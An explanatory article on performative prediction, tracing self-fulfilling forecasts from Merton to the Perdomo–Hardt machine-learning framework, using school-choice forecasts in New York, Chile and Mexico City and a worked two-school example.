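# Performative prediction: how predictive models change the populations they forecast, with school choice as a worked case

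## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Performative prediction is prediction in which using a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. A forecast of what people will do, unlike a weather forecast, may change what it predicts, because people can read it and because officials and companies act on it. Sociologists and economists have argued about the consequences since the 1920s. Since 2020 the subject has also been a branch of machine learning, the field that builds predictive models from data.

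A school district's forecast can change the applications it is meant to predict. Suppose a district lets families choose among its public schools and, before they apply, publishes a forecast that 60% of them will ask for one school. Some parents conclude that the school must be good because so many others want it, and decide to ask for it too. Others expect a crowd and look elsewhere. The applications then come from families who have read the forecast, and who may choose differently from families who had not. Districts do circulate such numbers. For example, Seattle Public Schools' *SPS Enrollment Planning* page lists creating and disseminating enrolment projections, for schools and for attendance areas, among the planning team's tasks.

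### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) defined the term as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He illustrated it with a parable about a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton thought such prophecies were peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the prophecy fails. Later writers mostly call it self-defeating or self-negating.

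Both kinds are common now that software makes many predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up.

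Whether a forecast makes its predicted outcome more or less likely depends on how people respond to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. People who join a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits. School choice plausibly involves plenty of both, and sometimes the same family responds in both ways, because a school's popularity is a sign of quality but also a sign that seats will be hard to get.

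Merton warned that once the bank has failed, whoever predicted the failure can wrongly cite it as proof of having been right all along. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this misunderstanding part of the definition. For Biggs, a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if the belief causes the behaviour that makes it true and at least some of the people involved think the belief merely reflected how things already were. The test of causation is whether the outcome would have been different had the belief been different. A teacher who thinks a pupil gifted may produce good marks by teaching that pupil better, or may simply have spotted a gifted pupil, and the marks look the same in both cases. To separate the two, researchers have told teachers that randomly chosen pupils had unusual potential, then compared those pupils with their classmates at the end of the year. Likewise, a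 match between a district's forecast and its enrolment count does not by itself show that the district understood what families wanted.

### Forecasts that work through decisions

A forecast can affect families who never see it. A district uses its enrolment projections to hire teachers and set the number of places at each school, and those decisions shape the enrolment it later counts.

One disputed example comes from Seattle. *South End Students Deserve School Options Too* (2025), a parent's article in the South Seattle Emerald, describes what happened at Cleveland High School after the district sharply lowered its projected enrolment. The school lost 3.5 staff positions. The building has room for 1,000 students, but the district capped enrolment at 700 and put 129 students on a waitlist. A cap like that makes it hard for enrolment to exceed a low projection. Enrolment stops at 700 whether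 700 or 900 families want the school, so someone who looked only at the enrolment figure would think the projection had been sensible.

The piece is an opinion article by a parent with a stake in the matter, and it does not establish that the projection alone led to the cap. Other accounts support the mechanism. *Rising tensions over enrollment and school choice in SPS*, from the newsletter Rainy Day Recess, reports that district staff confirmed at a public meeting that they were assigning students to schools where staff already were, rather than moving staff to the schools students wanted. In Axios' *It's school application time for Seattle parents* (2026), a board member of a parents' group says that past caps at popular schools with room to spare drove some families out of the district. The district says in the same article that moving students as late as August left teachers unable to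 plan and forced last-minute staffing changes.

A planner's options for dealing with the feedback depend on whether it comes from publishing the forecast or from decisions based on it. A district could stop families from reacting to its forecast by not publishing it, but that would not help in Cleveland, where the forecast had its effect through the staffing budget. The forecaster also needs to know how parents respond if the forecast is published, and how the planner's colleagues respond if they use it to make decisions. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) analyses a forecaster whose prediction feeds into policy. If the forecaster knows exactly how the decision maker will react, the best forecast corrects fully for the reaction and is right on average. If the forecaster is uncertain about the reaction, the best forecast has to trade off bias against variance and is generally biased.

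### Two schools, Oak and Elm

A small invented example makes the feedback easier to see. A town has 1,000 families with one child each and two schools, Oak and Elm, with 500 seats apiece. Before families apply, the district publishes a forecast θ (the Greek letter theta) of the share who will ask for Oak as their first choice. The share who then do so is

m(θ) = 0.3 + 0.5θ.

The 0.5 is the response strength, written b. Raising the forecast by 10 percentage points increases actual demand for Oak by 5 points, so on balance the town's families are trackers. The 0.3 is the demand that would remain if the district published a forecast of zero. The formula does not cover the case where the district publishes no forecast.

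| Published forecast θ | Families who ask for Oak | Actual share m(θ) | Actual minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 0.4 | 500 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 700 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

A forecast of 0.4 produces a share of 0.5, so it is too low. A forecast of 0.6 produces a share of 0.6, and it is the only accurate forecast, since θ = 0.3 + 0.5θ gives 0.5θ = 0.3 and hence θ = 0.6. Under the forecast of 0.4, 100 fewer families ask for Oak than under a forecast of 0.6. Because the response strength is one half, lowering the forecast by 0.2 lowers the share by 0.1.

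The two forecasts also lead to different numbers of applicants to Oak. With a forecast of 0.4, the 500 families who want Oak exactly fill it. With a forecast of 0.6, the forecast is accurate, but Oak has 100 more applicants than seats.

### Why a public forecast can still be right

Oak and Elm have a forecast that comes true because the formula is simple. For a long time it was unclear whether such a forecast always exists. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, in a 1928 thesis, thought it did not. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell his argument, any economic forecast published with authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome and invalidates the forecast.

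Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and Herbert Simon, in the same year, replied by asking when a public prediction could come true despite the reaction to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani considered price forecasts and distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because the forecaster keeps them back. Simon considered election forecasts. Voters who see a poll may move towards the leading party or the trailing one, which Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues call the bandwagon effect and the underdog effect in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. Publishing the result of an honest survey may therefore make it wrong. Simon argued that there is some other number that, if published, would match the election result.

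If forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast matches the outcome it produces. A graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis shows why. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response curve, which gives the outcome for each forecast, starts on the left edge at or above the diagonal and ends on the right edge at or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

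Let g(θ) = m(θ) − θ, the gap between outcome and forecast. Since m always lies between 0 and 1, g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 0. If m is continuous, so is g, and by the intermediate value theorem g equals zero at some forecast between 0 and 1, which is then correct. For Oak, g(0) = 0.3 and g(1) = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, with the zero at 0.6. The 1954 work used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the shares of ten schools. The argument holds whether m rises or falls, so a correct forecast exists even when a higher forecast lowers the outcome.

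This answers Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but it is of limited help to a working forecaster because it shows that a correct forecast exists without showing how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole response curve, including how far people will believe the announcement. If the families in the example trusted their district less, the 0.5 would change, and so, in general, would the forecast that comes true. There may also be more than one correct forecast. An S-shaped curve can cross the diagonal three times, and the forecaster's choice of number then helps determine which of the three outcomes occurs. Merton's bank has at least two correct forecasts, calm and a run, since either will happen if everyone expects it.

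The proof depends on continuity, which can fail. Suppose the town's families react only to whether the forecast for Oak is above one half. If it is, they fear the crowd and only 30% ask for Oak. Otherwise, they see an easy way into a good school and 70% ask for it. Every forecast is then wrong, because the curve jumps from 0.7 to 0.3 just after 0.5 and never touches the diagonal.

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the sociologist Richard Henshel as concluding that real reactions to forecasts are so seldom continuous that the 1954 result rarely applies.

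The objection that *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* reports looks weaker for a large crowd than for a single official. A thousand families will not all change their minds at the same figure. If one is put off at 45% and another at 55%, the total falls steeply but in small steps, and some forecast will be accurate to within a few families. But a district office that removes a teacher whenever a projection drops below a fixed number has its whole reaction at that number. Jumps are therefore a more serious concern when a forecast takes effect through official decisions.

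Jordan (1980) found another gap in the 1954 result. *On the predictability of economic events* shows that in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster can also get round the jump by randomising. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can efficiently find randomised predictions that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people respond. In the headline-reading town, the district could toss a coin each year to decide whether to publish 0.5 or slightly more than 0.5. Demand for Oak would be 70% in half the years and 30% in the others, which averages 50%, as forecast. Each year's forecast would still miss by 20 points, so it would be little help in staffing the school.

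### From families' lists to school seats

A forecast's effect on a family's application also depends on how the district assigns seats. In a centralised system, each family submits a rank-order list of schools in order of preference. District policy sets each school's priority order over students. For example, siblings of current pupils may come first, then children who live within walking distance. Many students have the same priority, and a lottery usually breaks the ties.

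An algorithm then combines the lists and the priorities. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, report that most school systems with centralised choice have adopted an algorithm called deferred acceptance. Each student applies to the first school on their list and, if rejected, to the next. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. An example from their chapter, with names added, has three students and three schools, North, South and West, with one seat each.

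| Student | Rank-order list |
|---|---|
| Ana | South, North, West |
| Ben | North, South, West |
| Cam | North, South, West |

North's priority order is Ana, Cam, Ben. South's is Ben, Ana, Cam. West's order never comes into play.

1. Ana applies to South, which holds her. Ben and Cam apply to North, which holds Cam and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to South. He has priority over Ana there, so South holds Ben and rejects Ana.
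3. Ana applies to North, where she has priority over Cam. North holds Ana and rejects Cam.
4. Cam applies to South, which keeps Ben and rejects Cam.
5. Cam applies to West, which has a free seat. Nobody is left to apply, and the provisional places become final.

Ana gets North, Ben gets South and Cam gets West. Ana and Ben would both prefer to swap, but then Ben would have a seat at North ahead of Cam, who has higher priority there. Deferred acceptance respects priorities, so Ana and Ben don't get their first choices.

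In exchange, the mechanism is strategy-proof, meaning that no student can get a better school by submitting an untrue list, whatever the others submit. The older immediate acceptance mechanism, which Boston and Seattle, among others, once used, lacks this property because it makes every acceptance final in the round in which it happens. With the same three students, Ana would take South for good in the first round and Cam would take North. Ben, rejected by North, would find South full and end up at West. If Ben had listed South first, he would have got the seat, because he has priority over Ana there. Students therefore benefit from knowing which schools will be popular under such rules. Che and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which about 80% of participants misreported their preferences under immediate acceptance.

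Strategy-proofness reduces the ways a forecast can change an application, but doesn't eliminate them. Under immediate acceptance, a forecast that Oak will be crowded gives a family that prefers Oak a reason to put Elm first. Deferred acceptance removes that reason if the list has room for every school. A family may still come to like Oak more after learning that others want it, or leave out a school it seems to have no chance of getting into.

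A school's cutoff is the priority or score of the last student it admits, and it shows how hard the school is to get into. Suppose Oak has no priority classes and ranks applicants by a lottery number from 1, the best, to 1,000. If 600 families ask for Oak and it admits 500, each has a five in six chance, and the cutoff is about number 833. If only 500 ask, all of them get in and the cutoff excludes nobody. This effect of the number of applicants on each one's chance is called congestion. The cutoff depends on every family's list, so families cannot know it when they apply. Their uncertainty is why a forecast of the cutoff is useful to them and why it can change their choices.

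Machine learning researchers took up these questions late. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the field's standard theory assumed that the choice of model did not affect the process that generates the data. In 2020, they published a framework with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, called performative prediction, that drops this assumption. It replaces the single public forecast and single response curve with a model that makes a separate prediction for each person and a population whose data change with the choice of model.

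## How families respond when told their chances of admission

New York City gives every applicant to its public high schools a personal forecast. Eighth graders, most of them 13 years old, apply through the MySchools website and choose from about 700 programmes in more than 400 schools. Since autumn 2024, the site has shown one, two or three bars beside most programmes for a low, medium or high chance of an offer. In *Chances of an Offer*, NYC Public Schools puts a low chance at 1% and a high chance at 99%, and expects about half of the students who see two bars to get an offer. Two students may see different bars for the same programme because the forecast depends on each student's grades, home borough, other priorities and the random number that breaks ties.

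### How New York works out the odds

The city developed the tool with Clemence Idoux and Viola Corradini, two affiliates of MIT's Blueprint Labs, according to *NYC Education Department developing tool to help applicants gauge high school admissions* (Chalkbeat, 2024). Economists from the lab reran the match 1,000 times on the previous year's applications, making a small change each time to imitate the natural variation in how families apply. For every combination of student characteristics, they counted the runs in which such a student got an offer from each programme, so an offer in 500 runs means a 50% chance.

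The reruns show how much offers would vary if families applied roughly as they did a year earlier. They leave out any change in applications that the bars cause, and NYC Public Schools says it does not know how the feature will affect families' decisions. Families would limit the effect by following its advice to rank programmes in their true order of preference, keep the ones where their chance is low, and add enough high-chance programmes to reach a list of 12.

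The Oak and Elm example shows how such bars could mislead families. Suppose that last year 600 families asked for Oak, and its 500 seats went to those with lottery numbers up to about 833. This year the district tells families their lottery numbers before they apply and shows them their odds at Oak, calculated from last year's match. Without the bars, the applications and the cutoff would be the same as last year's. But of the 400 families who would have put Elm first, about 333 have numbers up to 833, and 60 of these had assumed Oak was out of reach. They see three bars and ask for Oak. Now 560 applicants with numbers up to 833 compete for its 500 seats. The cutoff drops to about 744, and 60 families with numbers between 744 and 833 miss out, many of them after the district had told them their chance was high.

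Families whom the bars discourage affect the cutoff less. The 100 Oak applicants with numbers above 833 see one bar, and if they all give up on Oak, the cutoff doesn't change, because none of them would have got a seat. So at a school that admits from a single queue, the forecast loses accuracy mainly because of the applicants it encourages.

In December 2024, during the tool's first season, officials corrected the odds it showed for two popular Manhattan schools, Millennium and NYC Lab, the day before applications closed. The tool had been using the wrong number of open seats, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC extends high school application deadline after tech glitch*. Both schools had new admission priorities that year. The city emailed roughly 1,600 families who had applied to either school or marked it as a favourite, gave everyone five more days, and gave about 1,500 students until 10 January.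 Officials evidently thought that families might have acted on the incorrect odds. Such an error can be hard to notice, because a family that drops a school after seeing a wrongly low chance gets no offer from it, as the tool predicted.

Two years later, there seems to be no published evaluation of how the tool has affected applications. The share of applicants who got one of their top three choices has risen from about 77% in the last round before the tool (Chalkbeat, *NYC middle and high school admissions are changing*) to 82% in the latest figures (Zimmer, 2026, *The high school hunt*). But the city lifted its limit of 12 programmes per list the same year it launched the tool, and the number of applicants has since fallen from nearly 71,000 to about 68,000. The share is also a poor measure of success, because it would rise if the bars led families to put schools that are easier to get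 into first, even if every child ended up at the same school as before.

Some New York families start from their odds. Gould (2026), in *'Hunger Games' vs. 'hidden gems'*, describes a mother who toured 27 schools in six weeks after her daughter drew a lottery number that placed her behind 86% of applicants. The mother first asked which schools her daughter could get into, and only then which of those suited the girl. This is one family, and the poor lottery number alone might have led the mother to think that way, without any prediction tool.

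### Why one applicant's odds depend on everyone else

A forecast from last year's data can fail even if every family ignores it, because a different set of children applies each year. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, work out which admission rules this affects most. They start from the usual machine learning method, which trains a model on past applicants and their results, scores each new applicant, and predicts an offer for anyone above a fixed threshold. This method treats each applicant separately, even though each extra student admitted to a school with a fixed number of seats takes a seat from someone else.

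They define two properties of an admission rule. Both concern what happens when one newcomer joins a pool of applicants.

- **Instability** is the largest number of existing applicants whose results can change.
- **Variability** applies to rules under which a newcomer changes at most one existing result. It is the number of different admitted applicants who could be the one to lose a seat, depending on who the newcomer is.

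Let C(X) be the set of applicants whom the rule admits from a pool X, and let x′ be a newcomer. An admitted applicant loses their seat to x′ if they are in C(X) but not in C(X ∪ {x′}). The variability is the number of admitted applicants who would lose their seats to at least one possible newcomer, in the pool where that number is largest.

Suppose a programme gives one seat to the applicant with the best English score and a second to whoever has the best maths score among the rest. Dan has 90 in English and 50 in maths, Eve has 60 and 85, and both get in. A newcomer with 95 in English and 40 in maths would take Dan's seat, while one with 40 in English and 95 in maths would take Eve's. The rule has instability 1, because a single newcomer displaces at most one of them, and variability 2, because it could be either. If the programme had ranked everyone by average score, only Dan, whose average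 is lower, would have been at risk, and the variability would have been 1.

Rules that build teams can be much less stable. In one of the paper's examples, a music director wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists, runs out of cellists, and fills the remaining places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the director admits the cellist and a violinist who had missed out, and drops two bassists. One newcomer therefore changes the results of three existing applicants. If the director is assembling string quartets, one newcomer can change the results of up to seven.

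Dong and colleagues prove that any rule that always fills a fixed number of seats has an instability of at least 1. A model with a fixed threshold can reproduce only rules with instability 0, so it cannot exactly represent a school that uses such a rule. A model that predicts offers for the highest-scoring applicants, one per seat, can reproduce a single queue, which has instability 1 and variability 1. It cannot reproduce any rule with a higher value of either.

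New York's main admission rules all have instability 1, and their variability equals the number of queues. Open programmes, which rely mostly on the lottery, and screened programmes, which use grades, have one queue each. "Educational option" programmes have three, because they set aside seats for students with low, middle and high grades. A diversity scheme that reserves seats for disadvantaged students doubles the number of queues, to two or six.

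To test the theory, the researchers used applications to 199 New York programmes by about 58,500 students in 2021 and 57,300 in 2022. They computed every admission decision from the published rules, so that the rules stayed the same and only the applicants changed. They then trained a model for each programme on the 2021 pool and tested it on pools with more and more applicants from 2022. Accuracy barely fell for single-queue rules. It fell further for rules with higher variability, although the drop was little larger with six queues than with three. The paper shows these losses only in plots. It is also inconsistent about instability, since the abstract reports larger losses for less stable rules, while the results section describes steeper losses for more stable ones.

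Predictions for the 2021 applicants who remained in the mixed pools got worse as 2022 applicants joined, even though the models had been trained on data from those same 2021 applicants. These students had not changed, but some who had won a seat against their own cohort would have lost it against the new one.

Even a single queue does not protect predictions against a large shift in the applicants. Grades rose so much that most students fell into the top grade tier in 2022, and Dong and colleagues found that predictions for screened programmes failed badly in some of their checks.

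New York's tool reruns the admission rules directly, so it does not need to represent them in a model, but it still has to assume who will apply where. It makes small random changes to last year's applications, which account for ordinary differences between years but not for thousands of families changing their applications at once because they have just seen their odds.

### Warnings in Chile and New Haven

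Experiments elsewhere show that families change their lists when they learn their chances. The best evidence on schools comes from Chile, whose national choice system uses deferred acceptance. Because the mechanism is strategy-proof, a family could in theory ignore its odds and list the schools it likes. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2021) points out that the family must first find those schools. That takes visits, phone calls and research, and people stop looking once they feel sure of a place.

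Many applicants become confident of a place too early. In a survey of 48,929 Chilean applicants, the most common reason for not adding another school was that they expected to get into one already on their list. Applicants at some risk of getting no place overestimated their chances of getting one by an average of 32 percentage points. Those with almost no chance estimated their chances at nearly 70%.

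Since 2017 the Chilean school application website has shown families a pop-up warning when their predicted risk of getting no place is 30% or more. It predicts this risk from earlier years' data and the applications already submitted. Arteaga and colleagues compared families just above the 30% line, who saw the warning, with similar families just below it, who did not. The warning led 21.6% of families to add schools to their lists. Those families cut their risk of getting no place by an average of 15.5 percentage points, a 58% reduction.

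In New Haven, Connecticut, the district emailed families with risky lists and directed them to a simulator for trying other lists. Of the families near the cutoff for a warning, 11.4% added schools, and those families cut their risk by 45%. In both places, the researchers randomly sent some families messages that encouraged them to add schools but didn't mention risk. Those messages had no effect, so the information about chances seems to have caused the changes.

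These policies were in use at scale. Every Chilean family above the line saw the warning, so the families who responded were already competing with others who had responded. The comparison at the 30% line could still miss harm to other families, because it does not show whether a warned family's new place would otherwise have gone to someone else. But most of the additional placements were at schools with spare seats, so those placements did not take a seat from anyone else.

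### Personal odds for college applicants in Chile

*College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale* (Larroucau, Rios and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of more detailed advice in Chile's centralised college admissions. Applicants there already know their exam scores and have five days to submit a list of degree programmes. In the 2022 round, the Education Ministry emailed a link to a personalised website to everyone who had applied in the first two days, and about 30,000 students opened it.

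All the students saw basic facts about the programmes on their lists. One randomly chosen group also saw each programme's past cutoffs beside their own score. Another group saw the cutoffs and alerts. A red alert marked any programme where the student's chance was below 1%. Students with more than a 1% risk of getting no place were advised to add safer programmes, and those almost certain of their first choice to consider more ambitious ones.

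The alerts helped, although the effects look larger in relative terms than in absolute ones. Among students whose original lists would have left them without a place, 4.0% of those who saw the alerts got a place, compared with 2.8% of those who saw no information on their chances. The researchers describe this as a 44% increase. After they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value was 0.099, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Showing students past cutoffs without the alerts led about as many to revise their lists but did not clearly improve their results.

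The researchers next asked whether these gains came at other students' expense. They reran the assignment using the original lists of the students who had seen cutoffs or alerts, and compared the result with the real assignment. Among students outside the experiment, 206, or 0.5%, did worse because of the changes. The system had room for the students who moved, since 20% of its 147,056 seats stayed empty and 55% of its 1,993 programmes had vacancies. The students who benefited were spread over 910 programmes, typically one per programme.

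The experiment reached only some applicants, so the researchers also simulated a market in which every early applicant received the full alerts. The ministry then expanded the policy nationwide in 2023, which gives a third set of estimates.

| Effect, in percentage points | 2022 experiment (measured) | Full scale (simulated) | 2023 rollout (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no place on their original list who gained one | +1.2 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
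| Students with a place who moved up to a programme they preferred | +0.6 | +0.4 | +3.6 |

The simulated gains are about half the size of the experimental ones, which suggests that congestion would be noticeable. The researchers think the simulation may exaggerate congestion because it builds a large market by copying the lists of a limited number of students, and real students' lists would differ more.

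The rollout could not test for congestion, so the last column does not rule it out. Because the whole target group had access to the advice, the researchers sent WhatsApp reminders to a random selection of students and used the reminders to estimate the effect of opening the website. Students with and without a reminder applied in the same market and faced the same final cutoffs, so comparing them would not show whether the advice had raised a cutoff. If a reminded student took a seat from a student without a reminder, the estimate would count that seat twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other.

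The 2023 round was also unusual because a new scoring scale had made past cutoffs useless. The website instead showed each programme's cutoff based on the applications received so far, and students could look up every programme in the system. Better information in a more uncertain year may explain much of the larger effect. Christopher Neilson, who co-wrote both Chilean studies, founded a company with ministry contracts for school assignment, an interest that Larroucau and colleagues disclose.

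### Mock-exam scores in Mexico City

In Mexico City, ninth graders list up to 20 high schools before they sit the exam that decides their priority, so they have to guess their own score. In 2014, Bobba, Frisancho and Pariguana gave a mock version of the exam in 90 middle schools in poor neighbourhoods (*Perceived Ability and School Choices*, 2025). In 44 of the schools, chosen at random, interviewers also told the students their results in private. Each student saw a bar chart of their own score, their class's average and the average of the previous year's applicants. The sample has 2,493 applicants.

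Students who received no feedback overestimated their score by 14.7 points out of 128 on average. Feedback reduced the gap to 6.5 points. It also made stronger students less likely, relative to weaker ones, to get a place in a technical or vocational school, while the share who went to elite schools hardly changed. Among students one standard deviation below the average in achievement, on-time graduation three years later was 5.4 percentage points higher with feedback, although the estimate is imprecise.

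Bobba and colleagues also simulated what would happen if all of the city's roughly 284,000 applicants received feedback. They estimated how much students value different kinds of school, separately for those with and without feedback, then applied each set of estimates to the whole population and ran the assignment algorithm. In the simulation, feedback raises the share of students who get their first choice from 16% to 25%, and the share who get any place from 89% to 91%.

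The simulated effects on graduation are less encouraging. In the simulation, students from better-off neighbourhoods choose other academic schools over elite ones, and high-scoring students from poorer neighbourhoods take the seats they leave. But the researchers estimate that attending an elite school lowers a student's chance of graduating on time by about 18 percentage points. The better-off students therefore become up to 10 points more likely to graduate on time, while the high-scoring poorer students who replace them become 4 to 7 points less likely to do so. The experiment could not have shown this because too few students received feedback for any elite seats to open up.

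The result depends on extrapolation, because it is driven by the response of better-off students and the experiment included hardly any. On the study's index of neighbourhood wealth, the average student in the sample is 1.5 standard deviations below the average applicant. Wealth varies so little within the sample that this gap equals three of the sample's own standard deviations. The researchers inferred how richer students would react from differences among poor ones. Their model reproduces the city's actual cutoffs well, with a correlation of 0.88, but this tests the model only for a city without feedback. In the model's favour, simulating feedback for only the poorest applicants produced a modest gain for weaker students and almost no effect on anyone else, much as in the experiment.

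### Does personal advice prevent congestion?

The Chilean researchers conclude that advice about chances still works at full scale, while the Mexican researchers conclude that the benefits to graduation would largely disappear. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Both simulations show more students getting a place, and more of them getting one they want. The Chilean full-scale simulation ends once students have their places, so it doesn't cover graduation. Some of Mexico's rise in first choices also needs discounting, because the feedback changes what students want, and a student who stops wanting an elite school can get a first choice without an extra seat being added.

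Larroucau and colleagues suggest that Chile's policy succeeded because personal advice directs families to different schools, whereas advice about which schools are good directs everyone to the same schools, which then fill up. They contrast their policy with an earlier study by Allende, Gallego and Neilson, who gave Chilean parents information about school quality and estimated that limited capacity would significantly reduce the benefits of informing parents across a whole city.

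The argument is plausible, but the Mexican study counts against it as a general rule. An interviewer told each student their own score in private, yet better-off students still move together in the simulation. A low score can put many students off the same small group of schools, even though it doesn't name a school. In the Oak and Elm example, forecasts instead draw families to the same school. Each of the 60 families who switch to Oak gets a forecast for its own lottery number, and they all end up in the same queue.

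None of the three experiments compared personal with common advice to see which caused more crowding, so the explanation remains untested. Arteaga and colleagues found that personal warnings worked better than warnings about overall risk, but that finding is about whether families respond, not whether they crowd the same schools. Common advice also does not always lead to crowding. In an experiment that covered 165 schools, Corcoran, Jennings and colleagues (2018) gave students at high-poverty New York middle schools a one-page list of nearby high schools with graduation rates of at least 70%. The students applied to schools where their odds were better, and they were more likely to get their first choice. A trial of that size cannot show what would happen if every student in the city had such a list.

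Spare seats and a wide choice of programmes explain Chile's result at least as well. A fifth of college seats were empty, so students could move without displacing anyone. There were almost 2,000 programmes, so advice to "add a safer option" meant something different to nearly every student, and the alerts left students to decide which programme to add. The same alerts would probably do less good in a city whose popular schools are all full, however personal they were.

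New York has features of both places. With 700 programmes, families have many alternatives to consider, but the schools most families want have no room. Forecasts are personal, yet everyone with the same priorities and a similar lottery number sees the same bars, so families with good numbers will all see that popular schools are within reach.

How much families respond will depend partly on how many of them see their chances. *When Do Informational Interventions Work?* (Cohodes, Corcoran and colleagues, 2022) found that putting school information online in an earlier New York experiment did not change students' choices, apparently because few of them used it. Fewer than three in ten of the Chilean college applicants who received the first email opened their website. New York's bars are harder to miss, since they appear on the pages where families search for programmes and build their lists.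 If the bars cause congestion, it will probably be worst for students who would have just made last year's cutoff at a popular school. The next rerun of the match would include the new applications and correct the odds, but only for the following year's applicants.

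## A mathematical model of a population that responds to its predictor

In the framework of Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), the population depends on the predictor in use, so a forecast can be best in two senses. For Oak and Elm, 0.6 is best in one sense and 1.0 in the other, even though only 80% of families ask for Oak when the district publishes 1.0.

### Stable and optimal predictors

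Let z stand for the data on one person, made up of their features x, which are the facts the predictor uses, and the outcome y. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, both can respond to the predictor, whereas only the outcome could in the theory of public forecasts from the 1950s. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the predictor θ was about that person. A common choice is squared error, the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. The ordinary risk of a predictor is its average loss over a fixed population P:

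R(θ, P) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over people z in P.

The framework replaces the fixed population with a distribution map D(θ), the rule that says what population data result when someone deploys the predictor θ. A predictor's performative risk is its average loss on the population that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = R(θ, D(θ)).

Here θ appears twice, because the choice of predictor determines both the forecasts and the population on which they are judged.

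A stable predictor, θₛ, is the best fit to the population it produces:

R(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ R(θ, D(θₛ)) for every θ.

A performatively optimal predictor, θₒ, has the lowest performative risk of all:

R(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ R(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

Testing for stability means comparing all predictors on the population that θₛ produced, whereas testing for optimality means evaluating each predictor on the population it would itself produce and comparing the results.

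A district can check stability by refitting its model on the applications it received after publishing its forecast and seeing whether the parameters change. It can't check optimality this way, because it would need to know how families would have responded to forecasts it never published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable predictors to echo chambers, because the data that follow a stable predictor never give a reason to change it, even if another predictor would have had a lower risk.

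### Why the optimal forecast for Oak is 1.0

To apply the definitions to Oak and Elm, let y be 1 for a family that asks for Oak and 0 for a family that asks for Elm. The district makes the same forecast θ for every family. The loss is (y − θ)², which equals (1 − θ)² for a family that asks for Oak and θ² for one that asks for Elm.

Suppose first that the share who ask for Oak is fixed at p. The risk is

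R(θ, P) = p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ² = (θ − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the error from forecasting the wrong share. The second is the error from giving every family the same forecast when some choose Oak and others choose Elm, and it remains even if the forecast of the share is perfect. The risk is lowest at θ = p, so a stable forecast must equal the share it produces. For Oak, that is the accurate forecast of 0.6, and its risk is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

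To find the optimal forecast, let the share respond, so that p becomes m(θ) = 0.3 + 0.5θ:

1. PR(θ) = m(θ)(1 − θ)² + (1 − m(θ))θ²
2. Multiplying out the squares gives m(θ) − 2θm(θ) + θ².
3. Substituting for m(θ) gives 0.3 + 0.5θ − 2θ(0.3 + 0.5θ) + θ².
4. Multiplying out the bracket gives 0.3 + 0.5θ − 0.6θ − θ² + θ².
5. The θ² terms cancel, which leaves PR(θ) = 0.3 − 0.1θ.

The risk falls steadily as the forecast rises, so the optimal forecast is the highest one possible, 1.0, with a risk of 0.20.

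| Forecast θ | Actual share m(θ) | Cost of getting the share wrong | Cost of families' differing choices | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A forecast of 1.0 overstates the share by 20 points, which adds 0.04 to the risk. But it also leads 200 more families to ask for Oak than a forecast of 0.6 does. With 80% of families making the same choice, individual choices are easier to predict, which lowers the risk by 0.08. The false forecast has the lower risk because the loss counts only errors about individual families. If the district cared only about the total and used the loss (m(θ) − θ)², the forecast of 0.6 would be both stable and optimal, with a risk of zero.

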